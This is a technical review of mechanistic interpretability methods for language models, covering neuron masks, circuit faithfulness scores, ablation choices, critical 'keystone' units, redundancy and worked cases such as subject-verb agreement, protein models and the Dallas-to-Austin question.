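Each of the 200 units, or nodes, is one neuron at one token position. Llama 3.1 8B therefore has about 2.3 million nodes for a five-token sentence, and the circuit includes fewer than one in ten thousand of them. The circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons, because the same neuron can appear at several positions. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

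The important neurons also differ by position. At "secretaries" and "near", they are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether nouns are singular or plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, they are mostly in the final layers and relate to the form of the coming verb. Attention has to move the information that "secretaries" is plural from that word to "cars". The experiment does not treat attention heads as nodes, so they all keep running, using the output of the masked MLPs. The 200 neurons are therefore sufficient only in combination with all of the model's attention heads.

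The replacement values help too, because averages over one template's sentences still contain the information that a verb comes next, so the kept neurons mainly have to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. That is an interesting part of the computation, but much less than everything the model does to complete the sentence.

Preserving the connections between neurons means keeping far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues ablated connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get more than 80% faithfulness. A person can read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon but can't follow 100,000 connections by hand. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

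### Larger sets that did worse

The grammar result does not hold for every behaviour or every test. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits and scores them in several ways. In one experiment, the researchers ran the Mary and John task on Llama 3.2 1B, ranked the model's units by gradient scores and dropped the lowest 30%.

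Their count of "neurons" includes channels of attention heads, each of which is one head's contribution to one number in the residual stream. Of the 1,179,648 units, only 131,072 are MLP neurons. They also ran the test on whole attention heads and MLP layers:

| Units | Ranking method | Units kept | Patching score | Zero-ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head channels and MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
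| Head channels and MLP neurons | Single gradient | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Whole heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Whole heads and MLP layers | Single gradient | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Both scores measure faithfulness, and both leave the kept units working normally. The patching score replaces the other units' values with counterfactual ones from a matched sentence with different names, and the zero-ablation score replaces them with zeros. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than it does on the matched sentence.

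The set in the first row is therefore fully sufficient under patching but mostly insufficient under zeroing. Patching preserves what the two sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and zeroing removes it. The zeroing score of 0.24 means that the kept units can't do the task when the other 30% are silent, though some of the shortfall may also come from off-distribution activations. The patching score suggests that the ranking did find the units that track names.

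The faithfulness score in the second row is negative (−0.35) because the full model scores the right name 1.69 higher than the wrong one, while the masked model scores it 0.57 lower. Software that restricts faithfulness to between 0 and 1 would report zero and hide this reversal, so Seth and colleagues report signed scores.

Patching and zero-ablation scores showed the same disagreement across models. The test covered twelve circuits, one for each combination of six model families and two tasks, with whole heads and MLP layers as units. Every circuit had a patching score of at least 0.91, but the zero-ablation scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. Based on the patching scores alone, the circuits would seem about equally good.

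Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that a small chat model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, uses to recognise harmful requests. A circuit of 256 of the model's 364 heads and MLP layers preserved 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching. But when they zeroed the other 108 components, the model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones. Someone who deleted those components because of the 85% score would have removed the refusal behaviour they meant to keep.

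In one experiment, the patching score was a misleading guide to pruning. Seth and colleagues used ten ranking methods to remove 30% of Llama 3.2 3B, then tested it on yes-or-no reading questions. Methods with higher patching scores tended to leave a less accurate model, with a rank correlation of −0.78. When they instead reduced the numerical precision of the less important components, the zero-ablation score predicted accuracy (0.73) and the patching score did not (0.23). The pruning result comes from one model and one task, so it doesn't establish that high patching scores are bad for pruning in general, but it does show that researchers who plan to delete neurons need to test deletion.

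### Thousands of neurons in protein models

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used ordinary MLP neurons and searched directly for the smallest share that preserves most of a behaviour. They studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, models that read proteins as strings of amino acids and fill in missing ones. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with mutations in one copy. They hid an amino acid in one copy and studied how the models recover it from the other.

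They first found a circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers that preserved about 85% of the model's performance. They then kept all of the circuit's attention heads, ranked the neurons within each of its MLP layers by integrated gradients, and ablated all but the top few percent. They replaced the ablated neurons' activations with activations from a counterfactual protein, in which every amino acid in the unhidden copy was swapped for a biochemically similar one. They measured performance by the log probability of the correct amino acid, and searched for the percentage of neurons to keep that brought faithfulness to about 80%.

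The protein masks kept 2.8% of the neurons per layer in ESM-3 and 7.6% in ESM-C, or roughly 5,500 and 8,000 neurons in total. These counts are not directly comparable with Arora and colleagues' 200, because the grammar circuits cover one sentence template and select each neuron only at the positions where it matters. The protein masks apply to the whole sequence and must work on many kinds of natural proteins, with repeats that vary in length and position. A mask for a more varied behaviour probably needs more neurons, although the models, the metric and the replacement values also differ.

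Pomerants and colleagues ran the search on five samples of proteins, and the selected neurons varied between samples. In ESM-3, 9,461 neurons appeared on at least one of the five lists, but only 3,394 appeared on four or more. In ESM-C the numbers were 19,233 and 3,510. The researchers interpreted only the neurons that appeared consistently, which is a sensible way to avoid interpreting neurons selected by chance. But the 80% faithfulness was measured on the longer lists, so it does not show that the consistent neurons are enough on their own. The researchers suggest that some of the inconsistent neurons matter only for particular proteins.

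They also tested each circuit of heads and MLP layers on the other types of repeat. The circuit for mutated repeats worked on exact repeats, with a faithfulness above 1 relative to the circuits found for exact repeats. The circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on mutated repeats. Testing only exact repeats would therefore have produced a circuit that was sufficient for an easier version of the problem but not for mutated repeats.

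### How the score moves with the test

Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers measure them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-examined three published circuits, including the one for the Mary and John task, and found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation often produced significantly different scores. The choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of two circuit-finding methods, so CircuitKIT reports several scores side by side.

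The choice of metric matters as well as the choice of ablation, because a logit difference compares only two tokens. A masked model could prefer "are" to "is" by the same amount as the full model while giving most of its probability to an unrelated word. The log probability of the correct token would fall in this case, revealing the failure.

Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the masked model has 6 on one and 2 on the other. If the fully ablated network has 0 on both, faithfulness is (6 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 1, although the masked model's logit difference is off by 50% on each prompt.

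Scores above 1 are common enough to cause similar confusion. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose opening words are easy to misread. For one sentence type, a circuit of SAE features from the small model Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. In a Gemma model, two circuits scored only 0.07 and 0.23. As the researchers lowered the threshold to include more features, faithfulness approached 1, but slowly and with reversals. A score measured at a single circuit size can therefore depend heavily on which size the researcher chose.

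*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows the same pattern with attention heads. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label, while a random set of similar size from the same layers did about as badly as no heads. When the researchers expanded the set to 189 heads, it outperformed the intact model, probably because the mask had dropped heads that work against the right answer. The set is therefore sufficient for the task but does not reproduce the model's behaviour.

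The test prompts can matter more than the prompts that produced the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 with a simple gradient ranking that kept 5% of the connections. It used two versions of the Mary and John sentences that differ in the order of the first two names. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Circuit found on | Tested on the first order | Tested on the reverse order |
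|---|---|---|
| First order | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reverse order | −0.25 | 0.12 |

All four scores are poor, so neither circuit is sufficient. Both circuits scored better on the reverse order, even the one found using the first order. A difference of 0.3 between two published circuits could therefore come entirely from the sentences in their test sets.

#### A common test

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, makes such comparisons fairer by giving every method the same models, tasks and counterfactual replacements. One part of it tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept. In the circuit part, a method submits importance scores or a series of circuits of increasing size. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the benchmark computes

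$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. CMD, on which RelP averaged 0.08, penalises any distance from the full model, so lower is better. CMD is the better guide for explaining how a model works. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 at three evenly spaced sizes. Its CPR is about 1.0, as if every circuit matched the full model, because the overshoot at the second size makes up for the shortfall at the first. Its CMD is about 0.33, because both count as errors.

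On the benchmark, gradient attribution and trained masks outperformed the other ways of finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions varied too much.

The results also depend strongly on the task. On Llama 3.1, RelP had a CMD of 0.01 on the Mary and John sentences and 0.00 on arithmetic, but 0.15 on multiple-choice science questions. A method that is faithful on the sentences researchers use most often may be much less faithful on less regular text. The circuit part also does not show which of two neuron masks is better, because it does not score individual neurons.

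### A certified circuit

All these tests estimate sufficiency from a limited number of prompts, and most researchers report the estimate without a bound on its error. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) adds such a bound for simulations of a fly's nervous system, where a neuron is a model of a real nerve cell, not a hidden unit of a transformer. Its main example is a published walking simulator with 4,604 neurons, in which stimulating one neuron makes the 144 motor neurons produce a rhythm. Earlier researchers had reported that the rhythm survives with only 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, the motor neurons and three interneurons that connect them.

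The simulator has uncertain parameters, so Mahdavi and colleagues drew 32 sets of parameter values that had not been used to choose the circuit. For each set, they clamped the dropped neurons to zero and measured how much the rhythm score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell. They also checked whether the score stayed above the 0.5 that the original researchers required.

| Neurons kept | Number kept | Mean loss | Draws that passed |
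|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Published circuit | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| Published circuit without any one interneuron | 147 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Published circuit plus a fourth interneuron | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| Random set that includes the three interneurons | 221 | 0.015–0.024 | 32 of 32 |
| Random set that omits the three interneurons | 221 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

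Every set in the table includes the stimulated and motor neurons, so a random set of 221 has 76 other neurons. A set that contains the three interneurons works whatever the other 73 are, and a set that contains none of the three always fails. One of Mahdavi and colleagues' search methods had stopped at 221 neurons, and this control showed that 73 of them did nothing for the task. A sufficiency test on that set alone would have passed without showing which neurons mattered.

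The control also shows why a mask can easily outperform random sets of the same size. A random set of 76 of the 4,459 candidates would include all three interneurons only about once in 210,000 draws. Outperforming random sets therefore shows that a mask contains something important, but gives little evidence about the rest of its neurons.

Random sets are not always this bad. In a second simulation, of 2,488 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, the same search method removed up to 276 neurons and did no better than removing the same number at random. The damage depended on how many neurons were missing and hardly at all on which ones, so that model apparently had no small special set for a mask to find.

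#### What the certificate guarantees

Mahdavi and colleagues certify a set of neurons if, at 95% confidence, its mean loss is at most 0.05 and its failure rate is at most 20%. If the true failure rate were 9%, the chance of 32 passes in a row would be $0.91^{32}$, or about 5%, so 32 straight passes rule out failure rates much above 9%.

The bound on the mean loss is weaker. It comes from resampling the 32 observed losses, so it can miss rare bad cases that did not occur among them. A bound that makes no assumption about the distribution would be 0.216 above the observed mean of 0.017, which is far over the limit of 0.05. Getting below the limit that way would take about 1,400 draws. The mean can also be small even when an individual loss is large. The published circuit had a loss of 0.332 on its worst draw. Adding the fourth interneuron, which isn't necessary for the rhythm, made the circuit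 more reliable and cut the worst loss to 0.004.

Certification also depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit was the smallest set that Mahdavi and colleagues could certify. At 0.10, other sets of 148 and 149 neurons also passed, including one in which the fourth interneuron replaced one of the original three. In a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system, they certified a set that keeps only 93 neurons beyond the sensory and motor ones, but this required a tolerance of 0.5. The set loses 0.46 of the response, so few people would say it preserves the response.

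Researchers could apply the same method to neuron masks in language models, using new prompts instead of new parameter draws. If a mask preserved the model's preference on all 40 of the held-out pairs that Arora and colleagues use, its failure rate would be below about 7% at 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to sentences from the same template, with the same replacement values.

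## Testing whether the kept neurons are needed, and whether another set would do

A mask that passes a sufficiency test may contain neurons that the full model can do without, and the model may have other ways to produce the same behaviour. Researchers check this with the reverse test, which is the basis of the completeness score: they ablate the chosen neurons and see whether the behaviour fails. But ablating almost any large group of neurons harms a model, so a failure means little unless researchers also know how much damage ablating other neurons would do.

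### How much damage any neurons would do

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, looked for the neurons behind correct answers in a Llama chat model. They sampled many answers to each question and sorted them into right and wrong. From the quarter of MLP neurons that fired most often, they took the fifth whose activations were highest in right answers compared with wrong ones. This left 5% of all neurons, or about 23,000 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Masking them cut accuracy from 62.14% to 13.27%, while masking the same number of random neurons cut it to 41.89%.

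Let $m(\bar C)$ be the score with the chosen neurons $C$ ablated, and $m(\bar R)$ the average score with random sets $R$ of the same size ablated. The damage that depends on the choice of neurons is

$$m(\bar R) - m(\bar C)$$

This is 28.6 points, compared with a raw drop of 48.9. About two fifths of the raw drop would have happened with any 5% of the neurons.

Even 28.6 points may be too high. Random neurons from the whole network include many with activations usually near zero, and masking those changes little, so a fairer control would draw from the same frequently firing quarter as the chosen neurons. Zhu and colleagues also made a separate list of neurons for each question, using right and wrong answers to that question. If the answer is 18, the list may include neurons that only raise the score of "18". Masking them would lower accuracy without affecting general reasoning.

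A good control therefore matches more than the total number of neurons. Eswar and colleagues matched the number in each layer when they tested their refusal edits, and matching the typical size of the activations would also help.

### Tiny sets that disable a whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues reported in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (October 2025) that zeroing a handful of units can disable a large model. They added random noise to the input of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top units to zero one after another until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 units. In Qwen2.5 72B, zeroing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. The abstract attributes a perplexity rise of 20 orders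 of magnitude to this model, but that figure comes from Gemma 7B.

Most of these critical units are numbers in the output of MLP layers, not MLP hidden neurons. Qin and colleagues count the outputs of every component as units, which gives Llama 3 8B about 226 million units, compared with 458,752 hidden neurons. The units that feed the hidden neurons matter much less. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing the 1,000 most sensitive of them raised perplexity from 18 to 307, while zeroing the model's four critical units raised it to about 1.6 million.

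Qin and colleagues then zeroed every possible subset of the four critical units in two models. These are the resulting perplexities:

| Critical units set to zero | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The model needs the set of four units, but no single unit in it. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore rank all four near the bottom, as it did with the redundant neurons P and Q. Qin and colleagues suggest that each unit depends on input from the others, but then removing one should already do serious damage. The table fits redundancy better, since any one of the four is enough to keep the model running. A random control would almost never reveal such a group, because a random 5% of all units would include all four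 about once in 160,000 draws.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (May 2026) used a different method to find similarly critical sets. They call these keystone neurons, counting every row or column of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron. They gave each model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a multilingual task. In each block of each layer, they kept the neurons with the largest average activations on all four prompts, then zeroed more and more of them, starting from the top of the list. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a set of 90 out of 1,245,184 neurons.

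| Units set to zero | General knowledge | Competition mathematics | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone units | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| 64 random units | 73.9% | 51.0% | 11.7 |
| 1,408 random units | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12.0 |
| 14,272 random units | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.0 |
| 71,936 random units | 18.6% | 0% | 447 |
| 144,064 random units | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

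Bringing every benchmark score to zero took about 1,600 times as many random units as keystone units. In other controls by Ji and colleagues, removing random units from a single type of matrix did little damage. Removing the units with the largest weights did more. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, it cut mathematics accuracy from 75% to 11%, while removing an equal number of random units cut it only to 69%. How exceptional the keystone set looks therefore depends on which comparison a researcher reports.

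A single random draw can also mislead. In Qwen3 8B, removing 126 random units left general knowledge intact but lowered mathematics accuracy from 94% to 64%. Ji and colleagues give one figure for each control of this kind, without a spread, so a reader can't tell whether the draw included important units. Repeating the control with several random draws would show how much the result depends on which units are drawn.

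They also tested whether the keystone units merely supply a steady signal, like neuron C in the four-neuron example. They replaced each unit's activation with its average over a response, and in another test with its value at the first generated token. Every benchmark score still fell to zero. The variation in keystone activations may matter because it can be large in absolute terms, even though they found it to be small relative to the average activation. A unit that averages 100 and varies by 5% moves by about 5 from token to token, which could exceed the whole activation of an ordinary neuron.

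### Why a necessary neuron may explain nothing

Qin and colleagues give an example with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Asked for the capital of France, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of three critical units masked and 46% with two masked. With all three masked, the probability is 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens rank higher. The three units are necessary for this answer, but they are also necessary for the model's answers about chemistry and its Python code, so removing them does not show how the model knows the capital of France.

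An explanation of the answer has to say why the model prefers "Paris" to, say, "Berlin". Suppose the logit difference between the two is

$$F = s \times d$$

where neuron $d$ has an activation of 4 when the prompt names France and −4 when it names Germany, and unit $s$ has an activation of 1 on every prompt. On the France prompt, interventions give these results:

| Intervention | F |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
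| Set $s$ to zero | 0 |
| Set $d$ to zero | 0 |
| Give $s$ its activation from the Germany prompt | 4 |
| Give $d$ its activation from the Germany prompt | −4 |

Only the counterfactual replacement shows that $d$ alone distinguishes the countries. Zeroing makes the two units look equally important. Replacing real keystone units in the same way would probably do much less damage than zeroing them, because a matched prompt would supply nearly the right value at each token.

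A model that guessed at random among four options would get 25% of the general-knowledge questions right, so a score of 0% suggests that the damaged model no longer produces a usable answer. In the clearest case, zeroing the 126 keystone units of Qwen3 8B brought all four benchmark scores to zero but raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5. The model could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so the zero scores don't show that it had lost its knowledge of history or algebra.

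Ji and colleagues interpret the units as a backbone that many abilities use, and their fine-tuning results are consistent with that. Training only the keystone weights of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems raised accuracy on competition problems slightly, from 49.6% to 51.2%. Training them separately on safety judgements raised accuracy on that task from 71% to 83%. Because the same few weights helped with two unrelated tasks, neither result shows that the units are specific to mathematics or to safety.

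Researchers can detect general-purpose neurons by masking the neurons kept for one task and testing the model on another. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with mixture-of-experts models in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They scored each neuron by its direct contribution to the logits of the tokens in the model's answer and kept roughly the top one in a thousand in each layer. They made one list from ARC, a set of science questions, and another from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Masking either list did much more damage than masking random neurons. Masking the ARC neurons also substantially lowered accuracy on GSM8K, but masking the GSM8K neurons hardly affected ARC.

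Ying and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the breadth of ARC, which they say draws on more abilities than arithmetic. Alternatively, the ARC list may contain more general-purpose neurons, such as those that help produce any well-formed answer. Masking only the neurons on the ARC list that aren't on the GSM8K list would help separate these explanations. It's also unclear which model the result describes. The text attributes it to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but the figure's caption names Llama 3 8B, which is not a mixture of experts.

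Researchers who list the neurons for one behaviour should therefore also report how much removing them damages several other behaviours. Elhelo and colleagues built this check into their training objective, but researchers who rank neurons have to do it afterwards.

### When the rest of the network compensates

The reverse test can also miss neurons that the model does use. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated important attention heads, other heads increased their contributions and partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, and researchers now usually call it self-repair.

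Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 4.0. When a researcher ablates it, neurons in later layers receive a different residual stream and together add 1.4 more than before, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6, to 3.4. If the researcher also holds the later neurons at their original activations, it falls by the full 2.0. The first drop measures how much the model depends on the neuron, and the second measures how much the neuron contributed in the original run. A researcher who reports only the 0.6 may wrongly conclude that the neuron contributed little.

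Besides self-repair, a network can be redundant because several pathways work at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues, who found parallel pathways in Llama 2 7B that each contribute the answer token, using different parts of the text. Removing one pathway leaves the others in place.

Redundancy also explains why sufficiency and necessity tests can return different lists. Assume that extra working neurons never hurt. Then removing a set of neurons breaks the behaviour exactly when the set includes at least one neuron from every group that is enough on its own. If it misses one such group, that group survives and so does the behaviour. For two neurons P and Q, this gives:

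| What the later layer needs | Smallest sets that are enough | Smallest sets whose removal breaks the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | P alone; Q alone | P and Q together |
| P and Q | P and Q together | P alone; Q alone |

In the OR case, a sufficiency search correctly returns one neuron and a necessity search correctly returns two. Real networks break the assumption that no neuron works against the right answer, but the results of the two searches still differ.

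Redundancy also increases the number of sets that would be sufficient. If a behaviour needs one neuron from each of ten interchangeable pairs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest sufficient sets, each with ten neurons, and no neuron belongs to all of them. The results of two searches that chose at random within each pair would share about five neurons, a third of the roughly 15 that appear in either result.

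### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that such ambiguity arises in trained networks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on logical functions and enumerated every candidate explanation, which is possible only at that size. They tried both usual approaches, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

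If two different algorithms both pass every test, a researcher can't determine from the tests what the network computes. This is a more serious problem than a choice between interchangeable neurons, because two circuits with different neurons might still carry out the same computation, and either would then teach the researcher the same thing.

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked which situation holds in real language models. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a task that requires only copying. The prompt contains a random sequence of words and later repeats its opening, and the model has to continue with the word that came next the first time. The researchers divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control that mixes the bands.

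For each condition they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC, a greedy search that removes connections between attention heads and MLP layers if doing so changes the output little. This produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, so a naive comparison would have suggested that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

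To test this, they added the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits to the core that all five conditions shared, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. If the extra connections are specific to rare words, adding them should improve accuracy mainly on rare words.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
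|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the largest model, each circuit keeps about 2,250 of 80,581 connections, and two runs on the same band share only about 1,250. The supposedly specialised connections helped the other bands almost as much as their own, while adding the same number of random connections gained only 1 to 3 points. Circuits from one draw also did as well on another draw's prompts, with 99% to 102% of the original accuracy.

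Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern phantom specialisation. In their account, some connections can replace one another, and small differences between prompts determine which ones the search selects. Between 87% and 93% of the band-specific connections appeared in only one of the three draws, while 57–82% of the connections shared by all five conditions appeared in all three draws.

All 75 circuits also passed the necessity test. Removing only the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to no more than one right answer in 225 in the other six. In the largest model, this left about 97% of the connections working. Different sets of connections can pass this test because they have many connections in common, and removing any one set removes those too, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that would work.

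The shared core is only part of the mechanism. Connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia 1.4B and 71% in the smallest model. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. We would expect this if the model needs a few fixed parts and some of many interchangeable ones.

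To check that their method could detect a difference where one exists, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue requires copying from the prompt and another requires recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit comparison detected both the structural and the functional difference. They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and got the same pattern. Circuits from a gradient-based method shared only 28–60% of their connections with ACDC's and likewise showed no consistent advantage on their own band.

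The test could miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. When averages replaced resampled activations, the gain in Pythia 1.4B was 14.1 points on the condition's own prompts and 9.3 on the others. That gap was not statistically significant, but it is proportionally much larger than the one in the table. The models are also small, and the units are connections between large components, so a difference among individual neurons inside an MLP layer would not show up.

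Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a coarser test hides the ambiguity. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just the connections the search selected. In this study, that raised the accuracy of the shared core from 12–62% to 51–99%. Neuron masks are coarse in the same way, because a kept neuron keeps all its connections, so two researchers could agree on a list of neurons and still disagree about how those neurons work together.

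The studies of critical units give a rough example of how a necessary set of units may not be unique. Both teams examined the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B. Qin and colleagues broke the model by disabling four units, which raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text to about 1.6 million. Ji and colleagues disabled 42 units, which raised it to about 800. The set of 42 therefore probably doesn't contain all four of Qin and colleagues' units, though each team could truthfully call its set necessary.

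### A search for a backup circuit

Some behaviours may have less redundancy. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle reported one in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026), which studied how models choose between a person and a thing when completing a sentence. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" suits a thing. They measured this preference as the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus the average for about 450 nouns for things, then searched four models for the connections behind it.

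The circuits that reached 85% faithfulness contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The top 20 connections were necessary in every model, since ablating them reduced faithfulness below 10%. Ablating other groups of 20 did much less damage. Three searches with different samples of sentences found circuits that overlapped by 80–100%, which makes them far more stable than the copying circuits in Pythia.

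They then looked for a backup by deleting the necessary core from the network's graph of connections and running the search again on what remained. They did the same with the full circuit deleted. Neither search found a strong replacement, which they take as further support for the claim that the connections are necessary.

This procedure is better than only checking that the behaviour fails, because it gives alternative routes a chance to appear, but it does not rule out every kind of alternative. One of the highest-scoring connections carries the input into the first MLP layer, which appears to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Ablating that connection gives the layer "blinded" instead of "examined". Every later route that depends on the layer's output would then receive the wrong verb, so none could serve as a backup. Finding that a connection this close to the input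 is necessary may show mainly that the model has to read the verb somewhere. Ablating a set of connections in later layers, where the model makes the choice, would be a harder test of redundancy.

Punzo and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are unique. They searched and tested only on the 45–50% of sentence pairs that the model got right. When they changed both the sentences and the nouns, the circuits' accuracy fell to 5–52%, although the full models still scored 84–94%. When they changed only the nouns, to named people and things, they could run a new search. The new circuits did better on that task and overlapped roughly 40–70% with the originals. So even without a strong backup set for one task, a partly different set can work better on a slightly different task.

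### What "the neurons responsible" can mean

When several sets pass, "the neurons responsible for a behaviour" has no single meaning. If either of two sets, P or Q, is enough, a researcher can truthfully report that P can produce the behaviour alone, that removing both destroys it, or that both contribute when the network runs untouched. The right claim depends on whether the researcher wants to delete the behaviour, which requires a set whose removal breaks it, or to explain how the model normally produces it, which requires the neurons that contribute in the untouched run, including those whose loss the model would compensate for.

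Claiming that a set of neurons is the only one that would work needs separate evidence, which comes from repeating the search with new prompts, other random starts and a different scoring method. If the results nearly coincide, as the animacy circuits did across samples, the researcher has some grounds for speaking of one set. If they differ, as the LRP and IG rows that each made a model refuse requests did, the researcher should report having found a set that works, and how much it overlaps with the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which separates stable parts from accidents of the search. But a majority rule can also discard parts that matter. If a behaviour needs one neuron from each of ten interchangeable pairs, each neuron appears in about half of the runs, so the rule would keep or drop it more or less by chance and could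 lose both neurons of a pair.

A short list of neurons can leave out many of those a model uses to recall a fact. Shone and Dunlap reported in November 2026 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons are mostly related to the fact. Ten neurons might be enough to produce the right answer when the others are ablated in some way, but if those ten were removed, the model could usually still recall the fact. A researcher can describe the larger group by reading a sample of its neurons, but would have to find most of them to erase the fact.

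## A worked case: from a prompt about Dallas to 23 neurons

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The question never mentions Texas, so researchers use it to test whether a model works out the middle step internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such questions in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method, which works on a replacement model, in which an easier-to-read component imitates the original MLPs.

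Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the real neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. They wrote 50 questions of this kind and traced each one. For Dallas, they narrowed the model's 458,752 neurons to 257, mainly by score, and then to 23 by reading descriptions of them. This was only selection, so the neurons left off the list kept working normally.

### From 458,752 neurons to 257

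The prompt contains the question and the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so the next token should be "Austin". Arora and colleagues used RelP to score every neuron at every token by how much it added to the sum of the model's five highest logits. Judging by later experiments on the same prompt, the five tokens were probably "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas".

Summing the logits affects which neurons qualify. A neuron that raises all five by 1 scores 5 even though it doesn't help the model choose among them, while one that raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers "Texas" by 1 scores zero, although it helps the model answer with the capital instead of the state.

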